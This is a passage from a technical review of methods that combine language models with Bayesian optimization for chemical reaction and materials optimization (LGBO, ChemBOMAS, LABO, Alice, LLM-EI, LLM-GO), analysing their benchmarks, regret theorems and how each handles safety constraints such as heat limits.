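The software spreads a grid of points over the region and defines A as the average yield at those points. If the language model names a single set of conditions, A is a weighted average, with weights that decrease smoothly with distance from that point. Most of these yields are unmeasured, so the surrogate gives A a mean and a standard deviation.

LGBO multiplies the surrogate's probability for each possible yield function by exp(λA), where the positive number λ sets the strength of the advice, and then rescales the probabilities to total one. This makes functions with high yields in the region more probable.

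For a normal distribution, this multiplication moves the mean and changes nothing else. If A has mean m and standard deviation s, its density is proportional to exp(−(A − m)²/2s²). Multiplying by exp(λA) gives another normal density with the same standard deviation and a mean of m + λs². The same happens to the whole surrogate, whose prediction at any candidate x becomes

μ_new(x) = μ(x) + λ Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

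Here the xᵢ are the grid points, the aᵢ are their weights, and k is the covariance under the current surrogate. All covariances, and therefore all uncertainties, stay the same.

LGBO sets λ to the confidence divided by the standard deviation of A, so A's mean rises by the confidence times that standard deviation. Suppose the region's average yield, written as a fraction, has a standard deviation of 0.10. A confidence of 0.8 then makes λ equal to 8 and raises its mean by 8 × 0.10² = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

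Putting this λ into the formula gives the shift at a single candidate:

shift(x) = q × r(x) × s(x)

where q is the confidence, r(x) is the correlation between the yield at x and the region's average, and s(x) is the standard deviation at x. Neither q nor r(x) can exceed 1, so one piece of advice cannot raise any prediction by more than one standard deviation. Under the upper confidence bound, the strongest possible advice has the same effect on a candidate as adding 1 to its κ.

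That is often enough to change which candidate the optimizer chooses. In the earlier example, with κ = 1, a nearby candidate scored 78 and a distant one about 72. Suppose the language model marks a region around the distant candidate with a confidence of 0.8, and the candidate's yield has a correlation of 0.9 with the region's average. The shift is about 14 points, which raises the distant candidate's score to about 86. If the nearby candidate is almost uncorrelated with the region, its score stays near 78, and the optimizer chooses the distant candidate.

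The advice has less effect as data arrive. Once experiments have reduced the standard deviation of the region's average from 10 points to 2, a confidence of 0.8 adds only 1.6 points. The advice does not change the uncertainty, so it does not make an untested region look explored, as an invented result would.

### How much the stated confidence is worth

LGBO uses the language model's stated confidence without adjusting it, although such confidence is often unreliable. On one narrow task, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that in five of six frontier models, stated confidence either did not predict correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong.

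A later method, *CALIPER* (Chen, Ban and Fu, 2026), also shifts the surrogate's mean and leaves its variance unchanged, but it does not treat the stated confidence as a probability. It repeatedly checks which of three options best fits the results so far: using the advice with its stated confidence, using the advice without the confidence, or dropping the advice. In the paper's molecule benchmarks, advice without this check helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

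LGBO never compares the language model's past advice with results, and its prompt tells the model to treat background knowledge as its main evidence, even when past experiments conflict with it. A wrong idea about the chemistry can therefore return in every round. Even without such an instruction, language models may make little use of results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu gave open-source models randomly shuffled outcomes, and the models chose experiments no worse than with the true ones.

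LGBO thus corrects the language model mainly through the surrogate, and only where there are data. If the language model then suggests another untested region, its advice has full strength again.

### What happens to suggestions A and B

Suggestion B, 90 °C and 1.0 mol/L, is outside the declared temperature range of 20 to 80 °C. LGBO cannot run it this way, because the acquisition function scores only candidates within that range.

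B can still influence the choice. Yuan and colleagues define a preferred region as part of the search space, but they describe no step that rejects a region or point outside that space. If the software accepted B, predicted yields would rise for the permitted candidates most closely correlated with B, typically those near the 80 °C edge. The optimizer might then run 80 °C and 1.0 mol/L, where the temperature after a cooling failure would peak at an acceptable 163 °C. Unless the software enforces the heat limit, the optimizer might also run 80 °C and 1.3 mol/L, where the peak would be 188 °C.

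Suggestion A, 60 °C and 1.5 mol/L, is inside both ranges. If the laboratory never declared the heat limit, LGBO can raise A's predicted yield until A has the best score, and the laboratory will run an experiment that peaks at 185 °C. By definition this is not a leak, but the advice made the choice more likely. If the laboratory has declared the limit and the software applies it while searching for the best score, as Gryffin does, A cannot be selected, however high the confidence in it. The LGBO paper describes no such rule, but a laboratory could add one without changing the shift.

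When the constraint is learned, LGBO shifts the surrogate for yield but not the one for peak temperature. Given the same measurements, SafeOpt's safe set is therefore the same with or without the shift, unless a joint model links yield and peak temperature.

Constrained expected improvement gives less protection, because a better predicted yield can make up for a higher risk. A hot candidate with an expected improvement of 10 points and a 50% chance of meeting the limit scores 5, so it loses to the cooler candidate from the earlier example, which scored 5.9. If the hot candidate's yield has a standard deviation of 20 points, raising its predicted yield by 9 points increases its expected improvement to about 16 and its score to about 8. The optimizer now runs it, although the estimated risk is still 50%. If the peak turns out to be above 180 °C, the advice has contributed to a leak even though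 it didn't change the peak estimate.

### The first two experiments

The language model has more control at the start of each LGBO campaign, when it directly proposes the first two experiments before there is a fitted surrogate or an acquisition step. Yuan and colleagues don't describe any check of these two points against ranges or constraints in the main text or appendix, and they don't link to any code that might contain one.

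The appendix does include the prompt for later rounds, which tells the language model to respect the bounds and to reason about "feasible/unsafe ranges". The sample entry for constraints covers the format and order of the numbers and the bounds, but mentions no chemical hazard. Such instructions may make bad suggestions rarer, but they cannot prevent them.

As the method is described, either A or B could be a first experiment, although the rest of LGBO's design prevents points like B. A chemist would probably notice that B's 90 °C exceeds the 80 °C limit. The problem with A is harder to spot because someone has to calculate the peak.

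Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, distinguish errors that a system can tolerate if they are rare from errors that matter even when rare. A system can reduce the first kind by relying less on a language model as its record worsens. To prevent the second kind, they recommend an independently verified mechanism that stops the error from being executed. For LGBO, that could be a check of every experiment, including the first two, just before the equipment runs it.

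### What "provably safe" covers

Yuan and colleagues call LGBO "provably safe". They mean that misleading advice cannot make the search much less efficient. Like *LLINBO* (2025), which has guarantees for other ways of combining a language model with an optimizer, LGBO comes with a theorem, and this one bounds regret. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cumulative regret after n experiments is at most

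√(8nβγ), where β = B² + 2R²(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

B, γ and δ have the same meanings as in the SafeOpt theorem, and R describes the noise.

Misleading advice raises B from its value without advice, B₀, to at most B₀ plus the norm of the shift. Under LGBO's scaling, the norm of a shift set before any data is collected equals the stated confidence. For example, if B₀ is 2 and the confidence is 0.8, B rises to at most 2.8 and the regret bound rises by at most 40%.

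The theorem sets no limit on peak temperature, so an optimizer could satisfy it in the hot, concentrated corner of the invented reaction.

The regret theorem covers only a simplified version of LGBO. It assumes a single preference fixed at the start, whereas LGBO obtains a new one in every round. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a well-informed language model tends to keep suggesting similar regions, which is plausible but not part of the proof. The theorem also assumes the upper confidence bound with a fixed kernel, but the experiments used a form of expected improvement and re-estimated the kernel settings after every round.

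The printed proof also has a gap. In it, the optimizer subtracts the shift from the measured yields, fits the surrogate to the remainder, and picks the candidate with the best upper bound on that remainder. The proof then treats regret on the remainder as regret on the yield. Suppose the best conditions give a yield of 90% and have a shift of 8 points, while others give 85% and have no shift. The remainders are 82 and 85, so an optimizer following the printed rule could keep choosing the second set. It would then lose 5 points of yield in every run but have zero regret on the remainder.

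A simple repair is for the optimizer to add the shift back before choosing, as LGBO's description implies it does. The same steps then give the claimed bound for a fixed preference.

The theorem's other half gives a tighter bound when the advice points in the right direction. An alignment coefficient between −1 and 1 measures how well the shape of the shift matches the true function. In the proof, the strength of the shift is chosen to suit this coefficient, which nobody knows in advance. LGBO instead sets the strength from the stated confidence, so advice that points in roughly the right direction but is far too confident can loosen the bound. With B₀ = 2, an alignment of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.8, the norm that enters the bound rises slightly, from 2 to 2.08.

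### Tests on existing data

Yuan and colleagues first tested LGBO on public datasets, looking up or interpolating the result of each chosen experiment. They mainly compared it with ordinary Bayesian optimization and LLAMBO. All three used the same kind of surrogate and acquisition function, started with two experiments, and ran five times with different random seeds. The language model was Intern-S1, which its developers trained for scientific work.

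| Dataset | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lipid nanoparticles carrying cannabidiol | 768 formulations | LGBO improved faster and ended higher; LLAMBO started well and then levelled off |
| Settings of a liquid chromatograph | 1,386 runs | All methods fluctuated because of noise; LGBO ended highest |
| 3D-printed crossed barrels | 600 structures | Ordinary Bayesian optimization did well; LGBO ended highest |
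| Concrete mixtures | 1,030 mixtures | LLAMBO led in the earliest rounds; LGBO ended highest |

In another test, the methods searched 608 covalent organic frameworks, which are porous materials, for ones that separate xenon from krypton well. LGBO again did best overall, ahead of two additional methods that use language models.

The most informative test replaced the language model's suggested regions with random ones of the same size and confidence. On the chromatography data, the random regions slowed the early search and led to extra rounds of exploration. LGBO kept its advantage even when it started from the same evenly spread points as ordinary Bayesian optimization. So its gains on this data came from the content of the suggestions. Random regions are a mild test of bad suggestions, though, because a language model may be wrong in the same direction every time.

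The language model may also have seen some of these public datasets in training, so it could be recalling answers. Yuan and colleagues say their prompts reveal no task-specific objectives, which should rule this out, but the prompt template has entries for the experiment's type, purpose and objective.

None of the tests measured safety. The concrete task's description mentions realistic constraints on composition, but its specification lists only a range for each of the seven ingredients. The framework dataset has a similar omission. Ten of its 14 variables are mole fractions, each with its own range, and the upper limits add up to about 2.5. A search that used only these ranges could therefore choose an impossible composition, although one restricted to the 608 real frameworks could not.

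### The battery electrolyte experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested LGBO in the laboratory on electrolytes for iron-chromium flow batteries, which store energy in dissolved iron and chromium salts. They chose this problem because it has no benchmark dataset, so the language model could not have memorized the answer. The paper's text lists the concentrations of hydrochloric acid, iron chlorides and chromium chlorides as the key quantities, but the plot of the search shows iron, chromium and an additive. They combined their measurements, mainly of viscosity and conductivity, into one weighted score.

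LGBO passed 90% of the best observed score by the sixth iteration, while ordinary Bayesian optimization and LLAMBO each needed more than ten. LLAMBO and LGBO started from the same two suggestions, so a better start alone does not explain LGBO's lead over LLAMBO.

The size of the advantage is hard to judge. The paper reports five seeds per method for its experiments in general and mentions variance across laboratory runs, but it doesn't separately state how many laboratory campaigns were run. The true optimum is unknown, so the 90% is measured against the best result anyone obtained. The percentage also depends on where the score's zero is set. If poor electrolytes already scored 80 and the best scored 100, a score of 90 would be half the possible improvement.

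The paper reports no safety constraint for this experiment and no count of violations. It also omits the permitted concentration ranges, so a reader cannot tell how much acid the optimizer could choose. The chemists presumably had their own limits for handling hydrochloric acid and may have checked each recipe before mixing it. The six iterations are evidence that the advice can save experiments, but they do not show whether any suggestion was unsafe or, if one was, who or what stopped it.

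## ChemBOMAS: a language model that narrows the search and supplies artificial data

LGBO changes the surrogate's predictions but not its uncertainties. ChemBOMAS, the system of Han and colleagues, gives language models more influence. One module uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to divide the search space into regions, and the software then searches those that look best. The other module uses a smaller, specially trained model to predict the yields of untried conditions, and adds these artificial results to the surrogate's data. An ordinary acquisition function still picks the experiments.

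### Dividing the search space

The narrowing module starts from the chemist's lists of options, such as ligands, bases and solvents. GPT-4o uses papers, chemical databases and web searches to rank the lists by how strongly each is likely to affect the reaction. For each list, it names the properties that matter, such as the bulk of a ligand, and sorts options with similar properties into at most three groups.

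The ranking and the groups form a tree. The first level splits the most important list into its groups, the second level splits the next most important list, and so on. A complete path down the tree picks one group from each list, which defines a region containing every combination of the options in those groups.

To choose a region, the software scores the groups at each level by

average yield + C √(ln N / n)

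where n is the number of visits to the group, N is the number of visits to its parent, and C is 20. Suppose one group averages 60% yield over ten visits and another averages 50% over two. The first scores about 70 and the second about 72, so the search goes to the less explored group. The main text says the software keeps the five best groups at each level, whereas the pseudocode follows only the single best one. The scores change as results arrive, so a neglected region can return later.

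### What narrowing does to the limits

Narrowing cannot add conditions the chemist did not allow, provided that the software checks GPT-4o's groups against the original lists. Every region then consists of listed options, so suggestion B, at 90 °C, cannot appear if the listed temperatures stop at 80 °C. The check is needed because a language model can return a solvent that nobody listed. Han and colleagues do not describe such a check, but it only requires comparing names.

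Declared constraints on combinations still need a separate check, because the tree splits one list at a time. For example, a region that pairs ethers with high temperatures would include tetrahydrofuran at 100 °C.

A region can also lie entirely within the allowed ranges and still be a bad place to search. Splitting temperature at 40 and 60 °C and concentration at 1.0 and 1.5 mol/L divides the invented reaction's rectangle into nine equal blocks. The mildest corner of the hottest, most concentrated block is suggestion A, which exceeds the heat limit, so every other point in the block does too. A search that follows yield will favour this block. Even if the software kept five of the nine blocks, about half of the area it kept could be over the limit, compared with 29% of the whole rectangle.

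If the heat limit is a declared constraint and the software checks it, the search finds no permitted candidate in that block and has to move elsewhere. SafeOpt would also reject the whole block if its estimates of the peak were sound. Constrained expected improvement is less reliable because it ranks candidates against one another, so it still selects the highest-scoring one when all of them probably violate the limit. Narrowing the search then causes a leak, even though it adds no conditions, because it discarded the safer alternatives.

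### How ChemBOMAS makes and removes artificial yields

The second module uses a version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Han and colleagues first trained it, without yield data, to predict reaction conditions from the reactants and products of about 50,000 reactions, mainly from patents. They then fine-tuned it on measured yields for 1% of the conditions in each benchmark and used it to predict yields for the rest.

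The surrogate is a Gaussian process fitted to the measured and artificial yields together. It uses one noise term for both, and the paper does not describe giving the artificial yields less weight. The largest benchmark has about 50 measured yields and almost 5,000 artificial ones. Because every untried condition starts with an artificial yield, the surrogate could treat the whole space as already tested, leaving little uncertainty to guide exploration.

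ChemBOMAS therefore removes artificial results as the campaign proceeds. After each real experiment, it deletes those for conditions that the language model represents as very similar to the one just tested. It also deletes others at random, favoring those with high predicted yields. This restores some uncertainty where the optimizer is most likely to search. Between rounds, it retrains the language model on the new results and again predicts yields for the untried conditions.

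The artificial yields miss the measured values by about 19 percentage points on average. The reported R² on the three reaction datasets was between 0.13 and 0.20, meaning that the predictions explain 13% to 20% of the variation in yield. Always guessing the average would give an R² of 0, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 without fine-tuning scored well below 0.

Even the modest positive figures are uncertain. For the Suzuki data, the root-mean-square error was about 25 points, but the paper lists a standard deviation of only 22.5 points for the yields. If both figures are right, guessing the average yield every time would have been slightly more accurate. The dataset sizes are also inconsistent. The options listed for the arylation multiply to 1,728 combinations, but the table of statistics gives 3,678 results. The tables may describe different versions of the data.

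Better predictions did not always lead to better optimization. In a test without the narrowing module, fine-tuning on 4% of the data raised R² to between 0.54 and 0.67. The best yield on the Suzuki data rose from 89.0% to 91.4%, but it fell from 56.8% to 53.9% on another benchmark.

### Benchmarks and ablations

The benchmarks came from three published datasets of coupling reactions, one of which supplied two subsets. Chemists had already measured the yields, so the software only had to look up each result. Every campaign lasted 40 rounds, and Han and colleagues averaged the results of five repeats. They also tested the system with each module removed in turn. The table gives the yield at the start, the best yield found, and the round in which it appeared.

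| Version | Suzuki | Arylation | Buchwald, subset 1 | Buchwald, subset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both modules | 73.0 → 96.2% (round 3) | 78.7 → 81.3% (39) | 75.6 → 80.0% (23) | 53.3 → 56.8% (2) |
| Narrowing only | 60.4 → 82.7% (29) | 45.4 → 80.7% (40) | 59.3 → 79.9% (40) | 33.1 → 55.5% (32) |
| Artificial data only | 66.0 → 89.0% (37) | 46.0 → 79.7% (40) | 54.1 → 79.6% (31) | 12.9 → 56.8% (11) |
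| Neither | 54.0 → 83.2% (38) | 64.6 → 80.5% (35) | 45.4 → 78.9% (31) | 28.0 → 56.3% (34) |

Compared with using neither module, the full system started with a higher yield on all four benchmarks, but it raised the final yield substantially only on the Suzuki data. On the other three, the final gain was about one percentage point or less. Using either module alone could lower the starting yield. In the second Buchwald subset, artificial data alone lowered it from 28.0% to 12.9%, although the search then reached the best yield sooner.

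Another comparison tested ways of building the tree. On the Suzuki data, GPT-4o's groups and human experts' groups both led to 96.2% in three rounds. A search without a tree reached 83.2%, but it is unclear how much of that gap the tree explains. The paper says every method in this comparison received the same artificial data, yet the figures for the search without a tree are identical to those for the version with neither module.

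The round counts in the benchmark results also exclude the experiments needed for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 1% of the Suzuki data takes about 50 experiments before the first round, which is more than many laboratory campaigns can run in total.

### The laboratory test

Han and colleagues then tried ChemBOMAS on a palladium-catalysed coupling for a pharmaceutical company. Nobody had published data on the reaction, and the company wanted to use a tenth of the usual amount of catalyst. Operators ran 14 sets of conditions per round. The best yield was 90% in the first round and 96% in the second, compared with 15% for a chemist who changed one variable at a time. (The main text says that 43 experiments were needed, although two rounds of 14 make 28.)

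The first round used no artificial data, because there were no yields to train on. The software spread the 14 experiments evenly over GPT-4o's groups. In ten repeats of the round, every set included at least two yields above 60%, and seven sets included one above 80%. This is good evidence that the grouped design works for this reaction. But the test didn't compare it with a random design or an ordinary optimizer, so part of the success may come from trying 14 varied conditions at once.

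The reactions ran at 80, 100 or 120 °C in tightly capped tubes containing water and an organic solvent. Water boils at 100 °C, so the tubes had to withstand pressure at the highest setting. ChemBOMAS cannot take this into account. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks explicit safety and feasibility constraints and may therefore recommend hazardous conditions, and they say an expert should oversee it.

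### A false reading that admits suggestion A

ChemBOMAS invents only yields, which do not change the safe set if peak temperature has its own surrogate.

Artificial peak temperatures would change the surrogate for a temperature constraint. A laboratory might want to use them because measuring heat takes time, and a language model can estimate the peak temperature for every condition in minutes. The following example is hypothetical. ChemBOMAS and the two related systems described below do not feed artificial data to a surrogate for a constraint.

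As in the earlier SafeOpt example, a model fitted to real measurements predicts a peak of 172 °C for suggestion A, with a standard deviation of 8 °C. The pessimistic bound is 188 °C, so SafeOpt correctly rejects A, whose true peak is 185 °C.

A language model now supplies an artificial reading of 156 °C at A, and the software treats it as a measurement with a standard error of 4.6 °C. A Gaussian process weights information by the inverse of its variance. Here the variances are 64 and about 21, so the artificial reading gets three times the weight of the earlier prediction:

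new prediction = (172 + 3 × 156) / 4 = 160 °C

new variance = 64 / 4 = 16, so the standard deviation is 4 °C

The pessimistic bound falls to 160 + 8 = 168 °C, so A enters the safe set. The laboratory may then run an experiment that exceeds the limit by five degrees, which is a leak.

The reading does not have to be low to admit A. If the language model had predicted 172 °C, the same as the surrogate, the standard deviation would still have halved. The bound would then be exactly 180 °C, which is enough.

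Assigning a larger error to artificial readings reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With a standard error of 20 °C, one reading of 156 °C at A lowers the bound to about 185 °C, and A remains excluded, but four such readings lower it to about 178 °C. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but a language model that misjudges a reaction is likely to err in the same direction each time. A system that generates a value for every untried condition can also place far more than four artificial readings near a candidate.

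The removal rules in ChemBOMAS would not solve this problem. A real run at A would cause the false readings around it to be deleted, but only after the violation. The random deletion could do harm if applied unchanged to peak temperatures. It removes the highest values first, so it would tend to delete the readings that warn of a violation.

### LABO: a separate model of the language model's errors

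One alternative is to treat a language model's prediction as a different quantity from a measurement. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LABO*, take this approach. Some of them also worked on LGBO. They write the true result as

f_R(x) = ρ f_L(x) + δ(x)

where f_L is the language model's prediction, ρ is a scaling factor, and δ is the remaining discrepancy. One Gaussian process learns f_L from the predictions. A second learns δ, using only conditions for which there is also a real result. The variance of the combined estimate is

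s² = ρ² s_L² + s_δ²

Further predictions from the language model can reduce s_L, but s_δ falls only when the laboratory runs experiments.

LABO uses this split to decide when to run an experiment. A campaign starts with three experiments that the language model proposes and 50 predictions spread over the search space. In each round, the acquisition function picks two candidates, and the language model predicts their results. LABO then calculates the share of the variance that comes from the discrepancy, s_δ²/s². If the share is above 0.75, the laboratory runs the experiment. Otherwise, LABO records only the prediction.

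For example, let ρ be 1, s_L 10 points and s_δ 12 points. The discrepancy makes up 144/244, or 59%, of the variance, so LABO relies on the prediction. If this reduces s_L to 5 points and the optimizer selects the same candidate again, the share is 144/169, or 85%, and LABO runs the experiment. However many predictions the language model adds, LABO's combined standard deviation cannot fall below 12 points without real data, whereas ChemBOMAS has no such lower limit.

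Chen and colleagues compared LABO with four other methods on six formulation tasks, mostly using existing datasets, and LABO performed best on all six. When they replaced its predictions with random values from the same range, the search was slower and reached a lower final value, so the predictions contained useful information. On the covalent organic frameworks, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.85 increased the number of predictions per experiment from 1.5 to 5.3, and the best final result came at 0.75.

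LABO models only the objective, but using its structure for a safety estimate would give some protection against the language model's errors. Suppose the language model again predicts a peak of 156 °C for suggestion A, with ρ equal to 1 and negligible s_L. If nearby experiments have shown that its predictions are too low, the estimated discrepancy might be 20 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The bound is then 156 + 20 + 10 = 186 °C, which excludes A. Without nearby experiments, the discrepancy might have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 °C. The bound is then 176 °C, which admits A. The correction works only where real runs have already exposed the error. If the language model is accurate under mild conditions but overlooks a decomposition under hot ones, its predictions would look trustworthy until the optimizer tried hot conditions.

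Two other features of LABO would need to change before anyone used it to constrain a hazard such as peak temperature. The threshold assigns real experiments to conditions where the link between prediction and result is least certain, which is efficient for yield but could be dangerous for peak temperature. The prompt also requires the language model to clip its predictions to a stated range. If someone entered a safety limit of 180 °C as the top of that range, the model could never predict a violation. LABO's theorem bounds regret, so it doesn't address either problem.

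### Alice: a language model that decides what counts as similar

*Dynamic language model representations for multi-objective reaction optimisation* (Sin, Segura and colleagues, 2026) presents Alice, a system from the drug company Roche and the Swiss university EPFL. Its language model supplies the surrogate's measure of similarity between experiments, and doesn't predict results or propose conditions. Alice describes each experiment in a line of text that names the ligand, solvent, base and other choices. A small language model, T5-base, converts the line into a list of numbers. Each objective, such as conversion or selectivity, has its own Gaussian process, which treats two experiments as similar if their numbers are close.

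The software retrains the language model together with the Gaussian processes after every round, so conditions that give similar results tend to move closer together in the model's representation. This spares chemists from finding numerical descriptions that suit both a phosphine ligand and zinc metal. On published data for a nickel-catalysed coupling, Alice needed about 13 experiments after the first five to come within 10% of the best possible set of trade-offs between yield and selectivity, compared with about 25 for conventional representations.

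Sin and colleagues also used Alice in the laboratory, on a reaction that attaches a cyanide group to an aromatic ring. The listed options gave 36,000 combinations, and 30,000 remained after the researchers removed those with temperatures above the solvent's boiling point. The cyanide sources included sodium cyanide, with a median lethal dose of 3.6 mg/kg, and the far less toxic potassium ferrocyanide, at 3,613 mg/kg. In the first 96 experiments, the best results all came from the more toxic sources. The researchers then restricted the second round to potassium ferrocyanide, and several sets of conditions gave more than 99% conversion and selectivity. Narrowing the search this way made the campaign safer, but the researchers had to choose the restriction themselves because Alice's objectives did not include toxicity.

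In a second reaction, a hydrogenation with chiral catalysts, the researchers added more reliable artificial data. For each real experiment, they added a copy with the mirror-image catalyst and reversed the sign of the excess of one mirror-image product over the other. Symmetry requires this result in surroundings that are not themselves chiral, whereas a language model's guess has no comparable justification. Symmetry would also justify copying a measured peak temperature to the mirror-image catalyst, since both reactions release the same heat.

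Using the representation to learn a constraint is risky for a laboratory. Suppose, in another hypothetical case, that hydrogen cyanide in the space above the reaction must stay below 10 parts per million. Before any measurements, the surrogate predicts 8 ppm for every cyanide source, with a standard deviation of 4 ppm. The laboratory then runs the reaction with potassium ferrocyanide, whose cyanide is tightly bound to iron, and measures 1 ppm.

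If the representation gives sodium cyanide a correlation of 0.3 with that run, its predicted level is 5.9 ppm and its pessimistic bound is 13.5 ppm, so it stays excluded. If the correlation is 0.9, the prediction falls to 1.7 ppm and the bound to 5.2 ppm, so sodium cyanide counts as safe although nobody has measured it. The high correlation might come from similar names or from similar yields in earlier runs, and neither shows how readily a reagent releases hydrogen cyanide.

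Separate Gaussian processes do not fully prevent this in Alice, because they all depend on the same language model. Retraining that model on yields changes every surrogate's inputs, including the constraint's, so yield data could alter the safe set. Each surrogate has a small trainable layer that could learn to distinguish the two reagents, but it would need constraint measurements for both. A laboratory could avoid the problem by giving the constraint a fixed representation based on relevant physical properties and by keeping each new reagent out of the safe set until it has its own hazard data.

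## Choosing from fixed lists of reaction conditions: LLM-EI and LLM-GO

The cyanide experiment with Alice began with a complete list of combinations, and the researchers deleted those with temperatures above the solvent's boiling point. In a fixed-list campaign like this, the search space is a table with one row per experiment, and the optimizer only picks the next row. The laboratory can apply its declared constraints once, by deleting rows before the campaign starts.

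For the invented reaction, temperatures from 20 to 80 °C in steps of 10 and concentrations from 0.5 to 2.0 mol/L in steps of 0.25 give 49 rows. The heat limit removes 16 of them, including suggestion A (60 °C and 1.5 mol/L). Suggestion B was never on the list because it uses 90 °C. If the software accepts only row numbers from the remaining 33, it cannot run either suggestion.

### LLM-EI: a preference score from thousands of comparisons

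In *Distilling and exploiting quantitative insights from large language models*, Patel, Li and colleagues (2026), from the drug company Sanofi, use a language model to decide which part of the list to search first. Their method, LLM-EI, then picks a row from that part using expected improvement.

Before the first experiment, the software pairs rows at random and asks the language model which of the two would give the higher yield, and why. The model is never given results from the campaign. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of four models in a trial, so Patel and colleagues used it for the full surveys, which had 7,788 to 8,610 questions for each of the six main datasets. They had also surveyed human experts, but the answers were too few and not good enough.

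The software turns the answers into a preference score g for every row. It assumes that the language model prefers row j to row k with probability

P(j over k) = Φ((g_j − g_k) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 1 in the score means a 76% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 means 92%. A Gaussian process over g gives similar rows similar scores, so the software can fit a consistent ranking to answers that partly contradict one another.

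The scores reflect some chemistry, since their correlation with the measured yields ranged from 0.22 to 0.67 across the six datasets. When Patel and colleagues asked for yields directly on one of these datasets, the predictions did not correlate positively with the measurements. On five datasets the scores fell into two or three clusters, probably because the model was comparing rows by one or two simple features, such as the strength of the base. Clusters with higher scores had higher average yields, but the order within a cluster was mostly noise.

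### A cutoff that changes during the campaign

Because of this noise, LLM-EI uses the preference score only as a pass or fail:

score(x) = EI(x) if g(x) is above the cutoff, and 0 otherwise

Patel and colleagues set the cutoff at the 85th percentile of the preference scores for the first 30 experiments, lower it to the 15th percentile until experiment 40, and then remove it. With a list of 792 rows, the optimizer can therefore choose from about 119 rows at first, then about 673, and finally all of them. It picks the first experiment at random from the 119.

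Many laboratory campaigns end after 20 or 30 experiments, before the cutoff first drops. Such a campaign cannot find the best row if the language model's scores place it below the 85th percentile. The worst case is a model that makes systematic errors in its reasoning and gives poor rows high scores. Patel and colleagues did not see this in their data. They suggest checking the scores against the first few results, but LLM-EI as tested has no such check.

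### How many experiments LLM-EI saved

Patel and colleagues tested LLM-EI by replay, looking up the yield of each chosen row in a published dataset. The table compares LLM-EI with ordinary expected improvement, with results averaged over 50 runs of each.

| Dataset | Used to tune the cutoff? | Experiments needed to find the best row |
|---|---|---|
| Buchwald–Hartwig 1 | Yes | 32 → 13 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig 2 | Yes | 22 → 11 |
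| Buchwald–Hartwig 3 and 5 | Yes | No significant difference |
| Buchwald–Hartwig 4 | Yes | No significant difference, but 19 → 9 to reach 99% of the best yield |
| Direct arylation | No | 89 → 33 |
| Amide couplings 1 and 2 | No | Fewer than half as many |
| Amide coupling 3 | No | A smaller but significant reduction |

The last three lines of the table, which cover the amide datasets, are the fairest evidence. An automatic search chose the cutoff schedule because it worked well on the Buchwald–Hartwig data, so the gains there are partly due to fitting. The amide datasets also appeared in 2025, after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training ended, so the model could not have recalled their yields.

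### If forbidden rows stay on the list

The language model in LLM-EI only chooses between two existing rows, so it cannot add new conditions to the list. If the list has been screened, bad answers only waste experiments.

As with the regions in ChemBOMAS, the filter can still steer the search towards dangerous conditions if nobody has screened the list for them. If the language model ranks hotter, more concentrated rows higher and gives temperature and concentration equal weight, all of its top seven rows (about 15% of the 49) exceed the heat limit, compared with a third of the rows in the whole list.

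Even a declared limit can fail if the software applies it in the wrong place. Suppose the software keeps all 49 rows and multiplies the score of each forbidden row by zero. If the cutoff has already set 42 scores to zero and the other seven rows are all forbidden, every row now scores zero. Breaking the tie at random then gives a one-in-three chance of running a forbidden experiment, which would be a leak. Deleting the forbidden rows first avoids this, because applying the 85th-percentile cutoff to the remaining 33 rows leaves about five, all of them permitted.

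When the constraint has to be learned, nobody can screen the list in advance, but SafeOpt can work through it row by row, and a finite list meets one of the conditions of SafeOpt's theorem. SafeOpt has to start from mild conditions such as 40 °C and 1.0 mol/L and move outwards, but the preference cutoff would hide those rows and leave only hot, concentrated ones that SafeOpt rejects. To use both, the laboratory would have to apply the cutoff within the current safe set and exempt the expanders, which are the experiments that enlarge that set.

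### LLM-GO: the language model chooses alone

MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) removed the surrogate and the acquisition function. Their paper, *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, describes LLM-GO, which gives a language model the list of options for each variable, the goal and all results so far. The model outputs an analysis of the trends, a hypothesis, and the next experiment with the reasons for choosing it.

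They compared 18 configurations of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with six versions of Bayesian optimization and with random choice. Each method ran 20 campaigns of 20 rounds on each of six datasets.

| Dataset | Combinations | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki coupling, conversion | 960 | Two reactants and a set of conditions |
| Suzuki coupling, yield | 3,696 | Two reactants, base, ligand, solvent |
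| Buchwald–Hartwig amination | 4,608 | One reactant, base, ligand, additive |
| Reductive amination | 768 | One reactant, amounts of two reagents, solvent, concentration |
| Amide coupling | 648 | Two reactants and a set of conditions |
| Chan–Lam coupling | 1,920, with 5,684 measurements | Two reactants, catalyst, solvent, base |

Some datasets distinguish between the methods much better than others. On the Suzuki conversions, even random choice had a median best result of 100%, so no method could do better. On the amide couplings, random choice reached 91.0%, the best Bayesian versions reached about 93%, and 16 of the 18 language-model configurations reached 98.8%. GPT-5, one of the two exceptions, had a median of 92.7%.

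The language models beat Bayesian optimization most clearly on the Buchwald–Hartwig and reductive amination datasets. MacKnight and colleagues report effect sizes above 0.5 for Anthropic and OpenAI models on these datasets, meaning that a randomly chosen language-model campaign beat a randomly chosen Bayesian one at least 50 percentage points more often than it lost. They conclude that frontier models match or exceed Bayesian optimization on the five single-objective datasets, but also report that versions of Bayesian optimization significantly beat many language models on some datasets.

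MacKnight and colleagues measured how evenly each campaign used the available options, on a scale from 0 (the same solvent every time) to 1 (all solvents equally often). The language models generally spread their choices more evenly than Bayesian optimization did, so their better results did not come from settling on one familiar set of conditions.

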